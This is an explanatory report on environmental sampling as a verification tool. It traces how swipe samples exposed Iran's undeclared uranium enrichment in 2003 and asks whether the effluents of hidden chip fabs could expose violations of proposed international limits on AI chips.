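# Uranium traces from enrichment plants and chemical effluents from chip fabs as evidence for verification

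## What would make an emission count as evidence of a hidden plant?

Environmental sampling means collecting dust, air, water, soil or vegetation and testing it for traces of an activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material to peaceful uses, first used it in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, sampling helped inspectors uncover undeclared uranium enrichment work in Iran. The method works because a plant that processes a material loses a little of it to its surroundings. Enrichment plants lose uranium, and computer chip factories, called fabs, lose fluorinated gases among other things. Atmospheric scientists already estimate how much of these gases whole regions emit. Some researchers now propose international limits on the chips that run artificial intelligence. If states adopted such limits, one of them might build a fab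 in secret, and inspectors would want to know whether its waste could expose it as uranium dust has exposed enrichment.

### What the two plants do

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only the rarer, lighter isotope can sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. Operators first convert the uranium to uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a solid at room temperature that becomes a gas at about 57°C. The *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses such plants, describes the usual method. The gas enters a centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder in which molecules containing uranium-238 move towards the wall and those containing uranium-235 collect nearer the centre. Each pass enriches the gas only slightly, so the enriched stream goes on to the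 next centrifuge and the depleted stream goes back to the previous one. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the number of stages at fewer than 20 for low enriched uranium (LEU, below 20% uranium-235) and about 60 for high enriched uranium (HEU, 20% or more), the kind that weapons need.

Two streams therefore leave the plant. For reactor fuel, the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* gives 3 to 5% uranium-235 in the product and about 0.3% in the depleted remainder. The same amount of uranium-235 must leave the plant as enters it, so a kilogram of uranium at 4% requires (4 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3), or a little over nine kilograms of natural uranium, and leaves more than eight kilograms of depleted uranium. Neither stream has the isotope ratio of natural uranium, and no chemical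 treatment can restore it.

A fab changes its materials less fundamentally, building up patterned films on a disc of silicon called a wafer. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), a US government review of a leading-edge site in Phoenix, describes the cycle. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, print a pattern into that layer with ultraviolet light, and etch channels along the pattern. They may then fire ions at the wafer to change how parts of it conduct. The cycle then repeats, with cleaning in between. Kiel University's *5.2 Process Integration* counts 57 deposited layers, 73 etching steps and 37 dedicated cleaning steps for a 16-megabit memory chip, which is long obsolete. That chip went through the printing stage 19 times, while IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* gives 80 times or more for a modern advanced processor. The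 Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS-Containing Fluorochemicals Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) explains that etching and the cleaning of deposition chambers both use fluorinated gases. Some of the gas ends up in the exhaust.

Frontier AI development takes thousands of specialised chips, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the scale of AI training by tracking chips, including new ones as they leave production. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It say that a batch of chips lasts a few years, while the capacity to make them can supply chips for many more, and propose a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback. An undeclared fab making such chips would violate either arrangement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points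 out that the political feasibility of agreements like these can depend on whether states can tell if others comply.

### Five tests for a signature

A signature is a measurable trace that indicates a particular activity. Signatures differ a great deal in strength. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that some emissions come only from the production of nuclear weapons, that others point to nuclear work of any kind, and that some would arouse no suspicion except as part of a pattern or alongside other information, such as export records. Five questions help to sort them:

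1. Specificity: does anything else produce the trace?
2. Range: how far from the plant can anyone still measure it?
3. Persistence: how long does it stay after the activity stops?
4. Suppression: how hard is it for the operator to prevent the release?
5. Information: does the trace reveal what the plant makes, or how much?

Natural uranium is everywhere, so finding uranium is not specific evidence of enrichment. An altered isotope ratio is almost perfectly specific. The only natural exception the Office of Technology Assessment mentions is ore in Gabon, where a slow chain reaction more than a billion years ago used up some of the uranium-235. Even so, an altered ratio proves only that someone enriched uranium somewhere, not necessarily near where the inspector found the dust.

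Specificity also depends on what the state has declared. LEU dust is expected at a declared LEU plant, while HEU dust there is a clear warning. Specificity is harder to achieve for fabs, because an agreement on AI chips could leave many other fabs running lawfully. A gas would be evidence of a hidden fab only if it distinguished that fab from the lawful ones and from any other industry that releases the same gas.

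The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a trace points to a hidden plant. It is the probability of finding the trace if a hidden plant exists, divided by the probability of finding it if none exists. The finding should multiply the odds that the plant is there by this ratio. For HEU dust in a country that has declared no enrichment, the ratio is very large but not infinite, because the dust could have arrived on contaminated imported equipment. For a gas that is in the local air anyway, the ratio is close to one, and a more precise instrument helps only if it can detect an excess that known sources don't explain.

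The farther an emission travels, the harder it is to measure. When UF6 escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles, which settle inside the building or drift out and land beyond it. In the IAEA's field trials of the early 1990s, samplers could sometimes detect a nuclear site's activities from several kilometres away. Gases travel much farther, but they thin out along the way and the wind shifts.

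Uranium traces are very persistent. The isotope uranium-236 forms in reactors when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. If a plant has ever enriched uranium recovered from spent fuel, uranium-236 can contaminate later batches for many years. Kelley, in *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, makes a similar case about a later stage of weapons work, when HEU metal is shaped into bomb parts. Uranium would get into pump oil, crucibles, waste lines, laundry water and septic tanks, and Kelley thinks the 24 days for which Iran could delay an inspection under its 2015 nuclear deal would be far too short to clean it up. This is more an engineer's judgement than a tested result. Kelley's main example, Iraq's Al Atheer plant, had not yet received any nuclear material when experts inspected it in 1991, so it could not show whether traces survive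 a cleanup.

A gas can last a long time in the atmosphere without staying near the plant that emitted it. Perfluorocarbons, one family of gases that fabs emit, have very long atmospheric lifetimes, but wind disperses them, so an inspector can't use them to detect a fab that shut down last month by sampling the air outside it. The dispersed gas adds to a worldwide background, and a new plume is detectable only if it stands out against that background.

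Even the best filters cannot eliminate a plant's uranium emissions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. It also says that a small, carefully run plant with high-efficiency filters, making enough HEU for one or two bombs a year, could be quite difficult to detect. Both can be true because detection depends so much on where the sample is taken. Laboratories can identify less than a billionth of a gram of uranium and can analyse a single particle a thousandth of a millimetre across. Filters may keep the dust outside the fence below even that level, but they do much less about dust that has already settled on the machinery indoors.

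The equivalent of the filter in a fab is abatement equipment, which destroys or captures waste gases before they leave the building. NIST records that the Phoenix site will abate 90% or more of its fluorinated greenhouse gases, as a climate measure. A state hiding a fab could install the same equipment, and the purchase would look ordinary because lawful fabs install it too.

The two kinds of trace differ most on the last test, information. An escaped uranium particle keeps the isotope ratio of the point in the plant where it leaked, so a collection of particles can show the range from depleted uranium to the highest enrichment the plant reached. The proportion of uranium-234, a minor isotope, can help identify the ore and the enrichment technology. Neither measurement shows how many kilograms the plant produced.

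A gas might do better on quantity. Leaving aside gases that form as by-products, a fab's emission of a given gas is

emission = amount bought × fraction left unused × (1 − fraction abated)

and anyone who knew the two fractions could work back from the emission to the amount bought, and from there to a rough number of wafers. A state hiding a fab would hardly publish them. If two fabs leave the same fraction unused, one that abates 90% releases exactly as much as one ten times its size that abates 99%. On the kind of chip, the outlook is poorer still. The notes on If Anyone Builds It say that some of the processes behind AI chips also make smartphone chips, and that the finished products are easy to tell apart, for instance by their large high-bandwidth memory. An inspector holding the chip can see that difference. There is no obvious reason why the exhaust should show it.

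### Finding, confirming and checking

How much each test matters depends on what inspectors are trying to do, and discussions of detection tend to conflate three tasks. Inspectors may want to find a site without knowing where it is or whether it exists. They may want to confirm a suspicion about a particular building, based on a satellite image or an informant's report. Or they may want to check a declared site, where they already have access, for activities its owner has not reported.

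Environmental sampling works best for checking declared sites. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and the dust helps to corroborate what the state has declared. How far the traces travel hardly matters when the inspector is in the room, but it matters a great deal how long they last and how much inspectors can learn from them. For example, the operators of a centrifuge plant could rearrange it to make HEU and change it back before the next visit. The records and inventory might look right, but HEU particles would probably still be there.

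Wiping surfaces with a cloth can't find an unknown site, because nobody knows where to wipe. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities*, a technical paper for the IAEA, lists three requirements for the search. The site must emit a signature that travels, and analysts must be able to distinguish it from the background and attribute it to a source. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called this kind of search "much more problematic" than work at declared sites. Plumes wander, so a network needs a great many air stations, and it has to sample often to catch a short release. Rivers are more practical, since samplers can follow a positive result upstream, but a small plant can limit its liquid waste, and in dry country there may be too little rain to wash the dust into streams. Laboratories have improved since the OTA study was published in 1995, but the problems with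 wandering plumes and low rainfall remain.

Confirming a suspicion falls somewhere between the two, and much depends on access. A signature must be detectable hundreds of metres from its source if inspectors can sample only at the fence line, but its range hardly matters if they can sample inside. When the 1995 study appeared, the IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site only on firm grounds, and routine inspectors did not usually get into the building next door. Evidence collected from a distance may therefore be useful even if it proves nothing, as long as it is strong enough to justify a visit.

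The value of a test can depend heavily on the job it is used for. In an invented example, a test detects 90% of hidden fabs and gives a false alarm at 1% of innocent sites. If inspectors already think a building is as likely as not to be a fab, a positive result can make them about 99% sure. If they instead test 1,000 industrial sites, one of which is a hidden fab, they should expect about ten false alarms and, most likely, one true one, so any single alarm has only about an 8% chance of being right. That is far too low to serve as proof, but the test might still be very useful for narrowing 1,000 sites to about eleven, if the inspectors have some other way to examine those eleven.

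Measurements from a distant air station might show that a region emits more of some gas than its declared industry explains, without helping to check whether a declared fab is making permitted chips.

Effective inspections at declared sites also give a cheating state a reason to build elsewhere. Before 1991, Iraq had prototype plants for weapons material on the same sites as civilian facilities under inspection, and inspectors missed them. The IAEA believed that routine environmental sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed the programme. The Office of Technology Assessment reported this view but added that Iraq might have built the plants elsewhere if it had known about the sampling. That would have cost more and perhaps exposed the plants to other kinds of surveillance, but inspectors would have had to find the sites first, which is much harder than checking known ones. A state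 that expected good inspections at its declared chip fabs would have the same reason to build elsewhere.

Effluents can't help with any of the three jobs until the plant starts up. At Al Atheer, the experts recognised a weapons-parts factory from the building itself, which had elaborate ventilation and filters. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, across about 635 projects from 1990 to 2020. For most of that time there would be little or no process gas to measure, but there would be a very large building site and, later, a very large power connection. NIST expects each of the three Phoenix fabs to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, equivalent to a steady load of about 119 megawatts.

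## How did dust samples reveal enrichment in Iran in 2003?

Iran eventually let inspectors wipe surfaces inside the buildings they suspected, which is the easiest kind of environmental sampling. The inspectors still needed more than two years and another country's help to work out where most of the enriched uranium they found had come from.

### From a leak to a measurement

A centrifuge plant leaks very little. The UF6 inside the machines is at much lower pressure than the air outside, so a small crack lets air in rather than gas out. Most releases happen when workers connect or disconnect a gas cylinder, draw off a sample, or open a machine to repair it. The escaped gas reacts with moisture in the air almost at once:

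UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF

Hydrogen fluoride (HF) gas disperses, but uranyl fluoride (UO2F2) forms solid particles about a micrometre across or smaller, which settle on floors, ducts and cable trays. Shoes and trolleys carry them into other rooms. The reaction does not change the proportions of the uranium isotopes.

To take a swipe sample, an inspector puts on clean gloves, opens a sealed kit and wipes a surface, ideally one that nobody dusts, with a square of cotton about ten centimetres on a side. Inspectors usually take several swipes at each spot so that more than one laboratory can analyse them and the IAEA can keep one in reserve. They may also wipe their own hands and clothes before going in, because they could be carrying dust from an enrichment plant they recently visited in another country. Each cloth goes into two plastic bags with a code number, and the laboratory does not learn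 which country it came from.

The laboratory first checks the bagged cloth for gamma rays and X-rays, mainly to keep heavily contaminated samples out of a very clean room. It can then analyse the cloth in two ways. In the first, bulk analysis, technicians burn the cloth, dissolve the ash in acid, extract the uranium and measure its isotopes in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. This gives the total amount of uranium and its average enrichment, but the average can hide a highly enriched particle. If a cloth picks up ten billionths of a gram of natural uranium from ordinary dust and one small particle of uranium enriched to 36%, the average rises only from 0.72% to about 0.73%.

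Particle analysis avoids this problem by measuring specks one at a time. Technicians transfer the dust to a polished disc or a plastic film and then must find a few uranium particles among perhaps millions of others. One way is to put the film in a reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic that are visible under a microscope after etching. A technician can then pick out the particle with the most tracks, place it on a metal filament and heat it until the uranium evaporates into a mass spectrometer. The other way, called secondary ion mass spectrometry, is to scan the disc with a beam of ions, which knocks atoms off each particle and sends some into a mass spectrometer.

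It may seem surprising that a single speck contains enough uranium to measure. Take a solid sphere of UO2F2 one micrometre in diameter. Its volume is about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cubic centimetres, and at a density of 6.4 grams per cubic centimetre it weighs 3.3 × 10⁻¹² grams. Uranium makes up 77% of that, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² grams. Since 238 grams of uranium contain 6.0 × 10²³ atoms,

uranium atoms = (2.6 × 10⁻¹² / 238) × 6.0 × 10²³ ≈ 6.5 billion

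If the uranium is natural, about 47 million of those atoms are uranium-235. At 4% enrichment the number is 260 million, and at 36% it is 2.3 billion.

A mass spectrometer fails to count most of the atoms. If it counts one in a hundred, the natural particle still gives about 470,000 counts of uranium-235. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, here about 690, or 0.15%. Instruments have other, larger errors, but none large enough to make 0.72% look like 4%. A real particle may be porous or contain water, and so hold perhaps half as much uranium, but this hardly affects the result.

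By the same calculation, a typical dose of 10¹⁵ neutrons per square centimetre would split about 27 atoms in the natural particle and about 1,400 in the 36% enriched one, so the reactor method favours enriched particles.

Uranium-236, the isotope that forms in reactors, is harder to measure. If it makes up one atom in a million, the same particle contains only 6,500 uranium-236 atoms, and the instrument counts 65 of them, with an error of about 12%. Analysts also have to correct for uranium-235 atoms that have picked up a hydrogen atom, because these have almost the same mass as uranium-236. Measuring uranium-236 helps tell batches of uranium apart, because two batches with the same share of uranium-235 may have very different shares of uranium-236.

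### Natanz and Kalaye

The IAEA reported on the Iranian case to its board in a series of reports with the same title. The first, in June, was *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), where NPT stands for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2002 the IAEA's director general had asked Iran about media reports of a large underground nuclear site at Natanz. He planned to visit in October but did not get there until 21 February 2003. Iran then declared two enrichment plants under construction. The pilot plant would have about 1,000 centrifuges, and workers had already installed more than 100 casings. The commercial plant would have over 50,000 centrifuges.

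Building these plants without telling anyone did not in itself break Iran's agreement with the IAEA. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not have to provide design information until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Testing a centrifuge with undeclared uranium would have been a breach, but Iran said it had never done that and had relied on simulations and on tests without nuclear material.

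The IAEA had also seen open-source reports about the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never handled uranium. It refused to allow sampling there, arguing that it would be obliged to only under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran had not signed one. In March, inspectors saw part of the site. Officials kept one building closed, claiming it was for storage and they had no keys, according to the IAEA's report of November 2003. In May, inspectors saw the whole workshop but still could not take samples.

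The IAEA normally takes baseline samples before a plant receives any nuclear material, for comparison with later ones, and at Natanz it was able to do so. According to its August 2003 report, the IAEA told Iran on 11 June that samples from the pilot plant's chemical traps contained HEU particles. Iran did not put UF6 into the first centrifuge there until 25 June, so the plant's declared operation could not have produced the particles.

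When news of enriched particles leaked in July, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Iranian Uranium Question* (2003) warned that they would not necessarily prove a violation. They might have come from the enriched fuel Iran already had for its research reactors, some of it from the United States. The objection was reasonable, and comparing isotopes could test it. The HEU at Natanz did not match Iran's declared inventory, and further analysis found at least two types of HEU.

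Iran finally let inspectors take samples at Kalaye between 9 and 12 August. They noticed that the premises had changed considerably since March. Builders had removed walls and repainted large areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, and some officials suspected a cover-up. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes might affect the accuracy of the samples. Five weeks later it had results showing HEU and LEU particles that again did not match the declared inventory.

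Iran had already said in August that the particles must have come from contaminated centrifuge parts that it had bought abroad. This contradicted its earlier account that the programme was home-grown, dated from 1997 and used only open literature. Officials now said that the programme began in 1985, and that Iran had received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987 and later imported components.

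On 12 September the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with UF6. It later told the IAEA that it had run the first test in 1998 with xenon, an inert gas, and had used UF6 between 1999 and 2002. It said the highest enrichment it had reached was 1.2% uranium-235.

That is a tiny amount of enrichment, but it was enough for a breach because Iran had used uranium that it had not reported. The IAEA also concluded that the equipment at Kalaye was suitable for pilot-scale separation, so Iran should have declared the workshop as an enrichment facility. In the same letter, Iran admitted to running a laser enrichment programme and separating a small amount of plutonium.

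### Whose uranium was it?

Iran admitted enriching uranium gas to 1.2%, but gas at that level could not have left the HEU particles in the samples. Some particles were enriched to 36% and others to more. Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran* (2004) quoted a diplomat close to the IAEA who put the highest at up to 80%. Either Iran was still hiding a much more successful enrichment programme, or the HEU had come from elsewhere.

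The IAEA considered several ways in which HEU could have reached the two sites. Used centrifuges from another country's HEU plant could have carried it in on their inner surfaces. The imported parts and the rooms where workers handled them should then have similar particles, and these should match particles from the supplier's equipment. If Iran had made the HEU itself, samples should show a wide range of enrichment levels. Iran could also have imported HEU without reporting it. Imported material of a single grade would tend to leave many particles at one enrichment level.

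At first the evidence only partly fitted Iran's explanation, and the IAEA's February 2004 report listed three discrepancies. Iranian-made parts had mostly LEU on them, while imported parts had both LEU and HEU, which was odd if all the contamination on the Iranian parts had come from the imported ones. The types of uranium at Kalaye differed from those at Natanz. Almost all the particles of 36% uranium came from one room at Kalaye, with only negligible traces on the imported parts.

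By June 2004 the IAEA had also found the 36% particles on a machine for balancing centrifuge rotors. Iran had moved the machine from Kalaye to another company, Farayand Technique. The IAEA's report that month plotted the particles' shares of uranium-235 against uranium-236, and a large group stood apart at around 36% uranium-235. The IAEA thought both the room and the machine had been in contact with more than trace quantities of this material, and noted that some research reactors outside Iran used uranium of that enrichment.

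The state thought to have supplied most of the parts had shared its own measurements by then. It told the IAEA that its equipment could not plausibly account for all the contamination, partly because the uranium in Iran had noticeably more uranium-236. The state had an obvious interest in denying responsibility, and the IAEA had not yet been able to take its own samples there.

The IAEA's September 2004 report was more favorable to Iran. It said that most of the HEU found at Kalaye and Natanz correlated "reasonably" with the HEU on imported parts. The IAEA also calculated what a plant in the possible country of origin would have produced. It concluded that it was plausible that the HEU may not have come from enrichment by Iran at those two sites, though it still could not explain the discrepancies.

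The IAEA lacked a good reference sample. In May 2005, Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the agency's laboratory for comparison, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005). The analysis took until early August. The IAEA reported in September 2005 that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's claim that most of the HEU was foreign. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, said more directly that most of the HEU particles came from parts that Iran had secretly imported from Pakistan through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official.

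"Most" left some unexplained. In November 2005 the IAEA (2005) was still analysing the sources of the LEU and some of the HEU.

Iran's explanation of the most alarming particles was largely true, but its claim never to have tested centrifuges with uranium was false. The HEU particles were much better evidence that Iran had left something undeclared than that it had made HEU. It had not declared its foreign supply network, for example, and discovering that was valuable in itself.

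Particles also seemed to support a false explanation that Iran gave for missing UF6. In March 2003, inspectors noticed that one of the small cylinders of UF6 imported in 1991 was lighter than declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had leaked from two cylinders through faulty valves while stored at the Tehran Research Reactor. At Iran's request, inspectors took samples from the storage area, which contained UF6 particles. The IAEA still did not find the leak technically credible, and Iran later admitted that it had used the gas in the tests at Kalaye. Iran then said the particles came from leaking bottles of domestically produced UF6, but the IAEA did not believe this either.

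### Who knew where to look?

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicised Natanz in August 2002, and the United States publicly confirmed in December that it was an enrichment site, as Kerr notes in *IAEA Report Highlights Inconsistencies in Iranian Statements*. Sampling did not find either Natanz or Kalaye. The reports from 2003 show, at least roughly, what led to each of the main discoveries.

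| Discovery | What first pointed to it | What laboratory analysis added |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz | Media reports, then Iran's declaration | Nothing |
| Undeclared import of uranium in 1991 | Confirmation from the supplier state | Samples from the cylinders were consistent with natural uranium, as Iran said |
| Centrifuge tests at Kalaye | Open-source reports, a light cylinder and experts' doubts | HEU and LEU particles that did not match the declared inventory |
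| Experiments to make uranium tetrafluoride (UF4) | Doubts that Iran could have designed a conversion plant without tests | Depleted uranium in a UF4 sample, followed by Iran's admission |
| Laser enrichment at Lashkar Ab'ad | Open-source reports | Little before Iran's admission, since it allowed sampling only on 6 October |

Expert judgement mattered a good deal at Kalaye. In June 2003, before anyone had sampled the site, centrifuge specialists visited Natanz, recognised the machines as an early European design, and concluded that nobody could have developed them to that level without testing them with UF6. Dust samples do not show dates or suppliers' names. After Iran's admission, the IAEA interviewed the man who had run the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001. There were no detailed technical or accounting reports, but he could produce his personal notebooks.

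It is hard to say how much the particles contributed to the October admission, because the missing gas, the specialists' verdict and the board's deadline also put pressure on Iran in the same few months. The link between evidence and admission is clearer for UF4, which Iran had denied making. In July 2003 a laboratory found depleted uranium mixed into a sample of UF4 from experiments that were supposed to have used only natural uranium. Iran had no such material in its declared inventory, and within weeks it admitted to the experiments. This sample was nuclear material that inspectors had taken for chemical analysis, rather than dust from a swipe, but the reasoning was the same.

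Dust sampling depends on comparing the samples with the declared inventory, and this comparison can also clear a state of suspicion. Samples from two facilities in Tehran contained depleted uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran suggested that the uranium came from imported shielded containers. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries that had supplied the containers and accepted that this was possible. Inspectors who took swipes in a suspected chip fab would also need reference samples.

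### Can a state clean up first?

Kalaye is the best-known example of a failed cleanup, though Iran may have rebuilt the interior for other reasons. Iran did the work during the roughly five months between the first request for samples and the first swipe, and inspectors still found uranium particles.

The size of the particles suggests why it is hard to remove every trace. A milligram of uranium that settled around a room over several years as one-micrometre particles would amount to nearly 400 million of them. A laboratory may need only a few, and a cleaning crew that removed 99.9% would leave almost 400,000, many of them in cracks, ducts and other places that are hard to reach. Painting the walls would not cover the particles inside a ventilation duct.

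Moving equipment may not hide the evidence either. The balancing machine carried its 36% particles to Farayand Technique, where inspectors could also find them. In early October 2003, Iranian officials said they had scrapped the centrifuges from Kalaye, but at the end of the month they presented them at Natanz, and inspectors took samples. Contamination that moves with equipment also makes it harder to tell where the uranium first escaped. For example, Iran said in May 2004 that the balancing machine had also been at Natanz for most of 2003.

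Demolition hides traces more effectively. Iran razed a site in Tehran called Lavisan-Shian after November 2003, and inspectors first visited it on 28 June 2004, six days after asking. In November 2004, the IAEA reported that soil and vegetation samples from the site contained no evidence of nuclear material, and that detecting any would be very difficult after the demolition. The clean result was therefore weak evidence about what had happened there. But demolition is visible in satellite images, and the IAEA kept asking about the site for many years.

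### The record since then

In most later cases too, someone else supplied a location and inspectors took samples to test what had happened there. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Later analysis also identified some LEU and slightly depleted uranium. Iran had moved containers out of the site in 2018. It later suggested that a third party might have deliberately contaminated the site, but the IAEA did not accept this. Particle analysis alone cannot easily rule out planted evidence, since a planted particle of real uranium looks like any other.

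In 2020 inspectors also found processed uranium at two more undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan. In a May 2025 report, the IAEA judged that Varamin, Marivan, Lavisan-Shian and possibly other places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It also concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in 2003, which samples from the razed site had not shown. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations.

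A finding at the underground Fordow enrichment plant was different because Iran had declared the plant and was openly making 60% enriched uranium there. Dawn (2023) reported that samples inspectors took on 22 January 2023 contained particles enriched to 83.7%. A weapon would typically use about 90%. The day before, inspectors had noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Iran said that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred. By May the IAEA had concluded that Iran's information was not inconsistent with this explanation, and it had no further questions for the time being.

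Inspectors could not tell from the particles how much gas had reached 83.7%, or for how long. A gram of uranium is enough for nearly 400 billion one-micrometre particles, so a very small amount of gas could have left plenty. To learn whether Iran was accumulating uranium at that level, inspectors had to measure its stock of enriched material, which they could do because they had regular access to it.

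Inspectors can no longer take dust samples at the Iranian enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, because Iran has not let them back in. The only facility that the IAEA has inspected since then is the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it is under military threat. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kilograms. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not been able to do so for about a year and a half. The United States, Britain, France and Germany raised this gap at the IAEA's board, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

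Nobody has sampled the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on the day the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

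## Can an enrichment plant be detected from outside its fence?

In field trials in the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors swiped surfaces in a building at the Lucas Heights laboratories where Australia had closed and dismantled a small centrifuge programme 14 years earlier. The swipes still showed enriched and depleted uranium, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Nobody has published a comparable result for samples taken at a distance. Kemp (2008) wrote in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* that there was no publicly known way to detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

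The field trials detected enrichment outdoors. In South Africa, vegetation from well outside the Pelindaba site carried its traces. River water is a poor place to look for them, and lichens and moss generally worked better. But Pelindaba's two plants had made highly enriched uranium for South Africa's bombs and fuel for its power reactors, and neither used centrifuges. A small, hidden centrifuge plant is much harder to detect.

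### Milligrams a year

Each centrifuge holds only grams of gas, at such low pressure that leaks run inward. Kemp (2010), in *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions*, worked out how much escapes anyway, using records from three centrifuge plants at Capenhurst in England. The median for the whole site was 0.015 grams of uranium per tonne of separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. Making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, enough for one weapon, takes between 3.5 and 7 tonnes of separative work, depending on how much uranium-235 the operator is willing to waste. At four tonnes a year, a hidden plant with Capenhurst's leak rate would release

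4 × 0.015 = 0.06 grams, or 60 milligrams of uranium a year

The centrifuges in the newest Capenhurst plant did about twenty times better, which would bring the total down to 3 milligrams.

Much of the uranium released comes from work around the centrifuges, such as changing cylinders, which is done at close to atmospheric pressure at Capenhurst. About half of the newest plant's emissions came from a workshop where technicians took vacuum pumps apart and cleaned them. That plant keeps the whole building slightly below atmospheric pressure and passes the air through filters that must catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across.

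Filters only partly explain the low releases. One of the older Capenhurst plants heats its cylinders with steam, which makes the exhaust too wet for such filters. Urenco, the operator, reported that it did not clean this exhaust at all, yet the plant released only 0.0081 grams per tonne. At that rate, a hidden plant with no filters would release about 32 milligrams a year.

Kemp warns against generalising from one site. Urenco has decades of experience and very good centrifuges, so a secret plant with cruder machines would probably leak more. But even if it leaked a hundred times as much as the Capenhurst average, it would release only six grams a year.

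Other signs of a centrifuge plant are faint too. Older gaseous diffusion plants give off enough waste heat that a satellite might detect it, but centrifuges use much less energy. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentioned the hum of the machines and a distinctive electrical signal that their power converters send back into the supply line. Neither would be easy to detect without already knowing roughly where the plant is.

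### Looking for the feed plant instead

Kemp suggested looking instead for undeclared conversion plants, which make the UF6 gas that centrifuges need. If the IAEA tracked all declared UF6 production and imports, a cheating state would have to smuggle the gas or make it secretly in such a plant. Conversion plants handle UF6 above atmospheric pressure, so leaks go outward. Finding an undeclared one would strongly suggest that a secret enrichment plant existed.

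A conversion plant, however, does not alter the isotopes, so its uranium has the same isotopic makeup as the uranium in ordinary dust, which is always present since average rock contains about 1.7 parts per million. Chemically, the two differ because uranium in dust is usually an oxide, whereas escaped UF6 leaves behind uranyl fluoride, which does not occur naturally. To tell them apart, analysts would have to identify uranyl fluoride in a filter full of dirt.

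To estimate how much uranium there would be to detect, Kemp imagined a plant converting 12.5 tonnes of uranium a year, enough feed for one weapon if the state is short of centrifuges but has uranium to spare. He assumed it leaked at the same rate as an American plant of the 1960s, 0.24 grams per kilogram of uranium processed. That comes to 3 kilograms of uranium a year, or roughly 4 kilograms of UF6 (his figure is 3.8). He then ran a weather model with winds recorded over Texas in January 2003.

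At 200 to 300 kilometres, the air held about 10⁻⁷ micrograms of uranyl fluoride per cubic metre. City air carries around 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, so uranyl fluoride would make up about one part per billion of the material on a filter. If the dust had the composition of average rock, it would contain about 2,000 times as much uranium, all of it natural, as the plume added. The result is also a little optimistic about detection, because Kemp chose a case in which the plume spread farther than in about 70% of the other cases.

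Many laboratory methods can detect a substance at one part per billion. Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride in such a mixture, though he thought fluorescence might.

His later measurements made the idea look much less promising. The table applies them to the same imaginary plant, and its last column scales his 2008 result in proportion to the release.

| Plant supplying the leak rate | Grams of uranium released per tonne | Release from the hidden plant per year | Share of city dust at 200–300 km |
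|---|---|---|---|
| US plant, 1960s (assumed in 2008) | 240 | 3 kg | 1 part per billion |
| Metropolis, United States | 16.45 | 206 g | 0.07 parts per billion |
| Port Hope, Canada | 3.65 | 46 g | 0.015 parts per billion |
| Pierrelatte, France | 0.11 | 1.4 g | 0.0005 parts per billion |

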